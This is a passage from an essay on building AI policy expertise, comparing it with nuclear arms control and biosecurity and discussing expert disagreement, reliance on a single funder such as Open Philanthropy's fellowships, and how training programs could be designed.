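The arms controllers Adler describes shared a theory of stable deterrence and drew on it when they testified against missile defense, but AI experts do not agree on the main danger. McNamara reports that some see little hard evidence that AI threatens humanity's survival and think the nuclear parallel distracts from more realistic problems, such as failures in national infrastructure. He adds that AI reaches so much of society that it is hard to agree which dangers should come first. The AI Frontiers commentary attributes the nuclear consensus to the specific and destructive way countries used the weapon. Klyman and Piliero note that AI has not yet caused mass deaths.

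The disagreement among AI experts is harder to interpret because, in McNamara's view, they are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked on government programs were. A company researcher who plays down a danger may be right, but outsiders have reason to wonder whether the company's interests shaped that view. A divided community with mixed motives can still affect policy. McNamara credits experts with helping to bring about President Biden's October 2023 executive order by casting doubt on America's voluntary guidelines.

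There is also more agreement on what to do than on why. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) describes an open letter that calls for a regulator and asks companies to make AI security breaches public. These shared demands are close to the common policy project in Peter Haas's definition of an epistemic community, though people can sign a letter for different reasons. Agreement about the danger does not settle policy either. Bengio wrote that when he briefed the United Nations Security Council, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his. He then accused them of not acting as though they believed what they said.

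The history of the Cambridge group suggests that funders needn't wait for a doctrine. Its members spent years in summer studies and working at RAND before they had a theory, and biosecurity specialists did useful work without agreeing on the risk. An AI program could similarly train people to do work that is useful under several views of the danger, such as investigating an accident or securing a company's models against theft. But those people will be less able to give the kind of unified testimony that scientists gave in 1969.

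### One funder, and its fellows in Washington

CSET, GovAI and Horizon depend heavily on Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as some nuclear groups did on MacArthur before it left.

The concentration has also caused political trouble. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon had used Open Philanthropy's money to place fellows in federal departments and in congressional offices working on AI legislation. Critics said the network was steering lawmakers towards the risk of human extinction and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also argued that the licensing rules some safety advocates favoured would protect the largest companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. He has since joined Anthropic.

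Horizon answered that it did not choose fellows for their opinions, and that the offices where they worked directed what they did. Open Philanthropy said that it did not select the fellows. These answers address the charge that someone was giving the fellows orders, for which the critics had little evidence, but not a subtler problem that Ford's centers also had. A funder can shape a profession without choosing anyone, by deciding which subjects get money and by relying on grantees who already share its interests. Horizon could test its claim by surveying its fellows' views on AI policy when they apply and when they leave, and publishing the results.

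Fellows with other funders also attract suspicion. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association. Criticism of the safety movement later came from the White House, when David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would suit it.

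Since then, the subject has become more partisan, or at least has attracted more campaign money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political committee that started with more than $100 million from investors and an OpenAI executive to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 it had reported no new donations for a quarter, and committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. This probably makes the fellows' work harder, because a congressional office that has just watched safety donors spend heavily on an election may be less likely to see a fellow with safety funding as neutral help.

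Dependence on one funder is not new, though. Sloan was nearly the only funder of biosecurity for a decade, and Ford started several of the arms control centers. A young field often has one funder because nobody else is interested yet. The remedy is to find others while the main one is still paying. TechCongress lets no funder supply more than 20 percent of its budget, so it always needs at least five. Most AI policy groups could not meet that limit now, but they could aim to meet it in five years. Canada and Germany's support for LawZero suggests that governments might be among the new funders, although a government that pays for expertise on its own AI policy creates a conflict of interest too.

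### A technology that touches every agency

The IAEA deals with one family of materials, while AI is used in bank lending, medicine, aviation and weapons. The AI Frontiers commentary concludes that existing bodies should govern AI, and gives the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models. If so, building a single profession of AI governance experts may be a mistake, because an official who approves AI for reading X-rays needs to know a lot about medicine and a moderate amount about AI models.

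Backovsky and Bryson rightly answer that the IAEA is much broader than its critics think. It works on medicine, farming and law enforcement as well as energy, inspects private sites as well as public ones, and combines political and technical work. But nuclear materials connect all of that work, and inspectors would have no equally clear common subject in AI.

Bryson's experience is a better guide to using experts. Germany nominated her as one of the first experts of the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had proposed and 29 states had joined by the time she and Backovsky wrote. At the first Trump administration's insistence, the partnership's rules kept it from developing high-level norms or policy, and its steering committee took this to rule out studying governance at all. The experts had little contact with the governments that had nominated them. They chose their own problems,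 worked as volunteers and wrote reports. Backovsky and Bryson contrast this with organisations that briefly convene experts to answer questions they already have. Carter's 1991 briefing worked partly because Senator Nunn already had a question.

American officials have many questions about AI and perhaps too few people to answer them. President Trump's director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In that time METR's measure will slightly more than double. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) urges the government to start rebuilding its own expertise at once.

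A government could do this with a small group of specialists on the most capable models and lighter training for many officials who stay in their posts. The Emerging Leaders program already teaches biosecurity this way to veterinarians, Army officers and hospital planners. A Horizon fellow costs about $150,000 a year, enough to pay for four Emerging Leaders places. A drug regulator who understood AI reasonably well would probably do more for drug safety than a visiting AI specialist who had to learn drug regulation first.

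### What the differences defeat and what they change

Three ways of building expertise fit AI poorly because of high industry pay, rapid technical change and the lack of any agreement on what to count. An academic stipend will rarely draw leading model researchers out of the companies, so funders who want them will have to pay much more or, as Bengio does, recruit people who will accept less out of conviction. A book on what models can do, written over a two-year fellowship, will be out of date by the time it is finished. And it makes little sense to train treaty inspectors, as New START's inspectors trained on each other's bases, before governments decide what they would inspect. Governments could pay now for research on how to measure computing and detect hidden chips, just as Vela began with research long before there was a ban on underground tests to verify.

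The other differences change a program's design without ruling it out. Because companies keep their work secret, independent testers need a legal right of access and a right to publish what they find, which the seismologists also lacked. Where experts disagree about the danger, a center should hire some who doubt its founders' view, as Harvard's did with Randall Forsberg, and give them permanent posts as well as fellowships. To reduce dependence on one funder, a center should publish a list of its donors and gradually lower the limit on the share that any one of them can provide. Because AI spans so many fields, most of the training should be spread across existing agencies.

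The speed of AI development also affects when funders should spend. They can pay early to teach fellows how institutions work and expect that knowledge to be useful for decades. Knowledge of AI models needs renewing every few months, so a program should keep part of its budget for bringing former fellows back.
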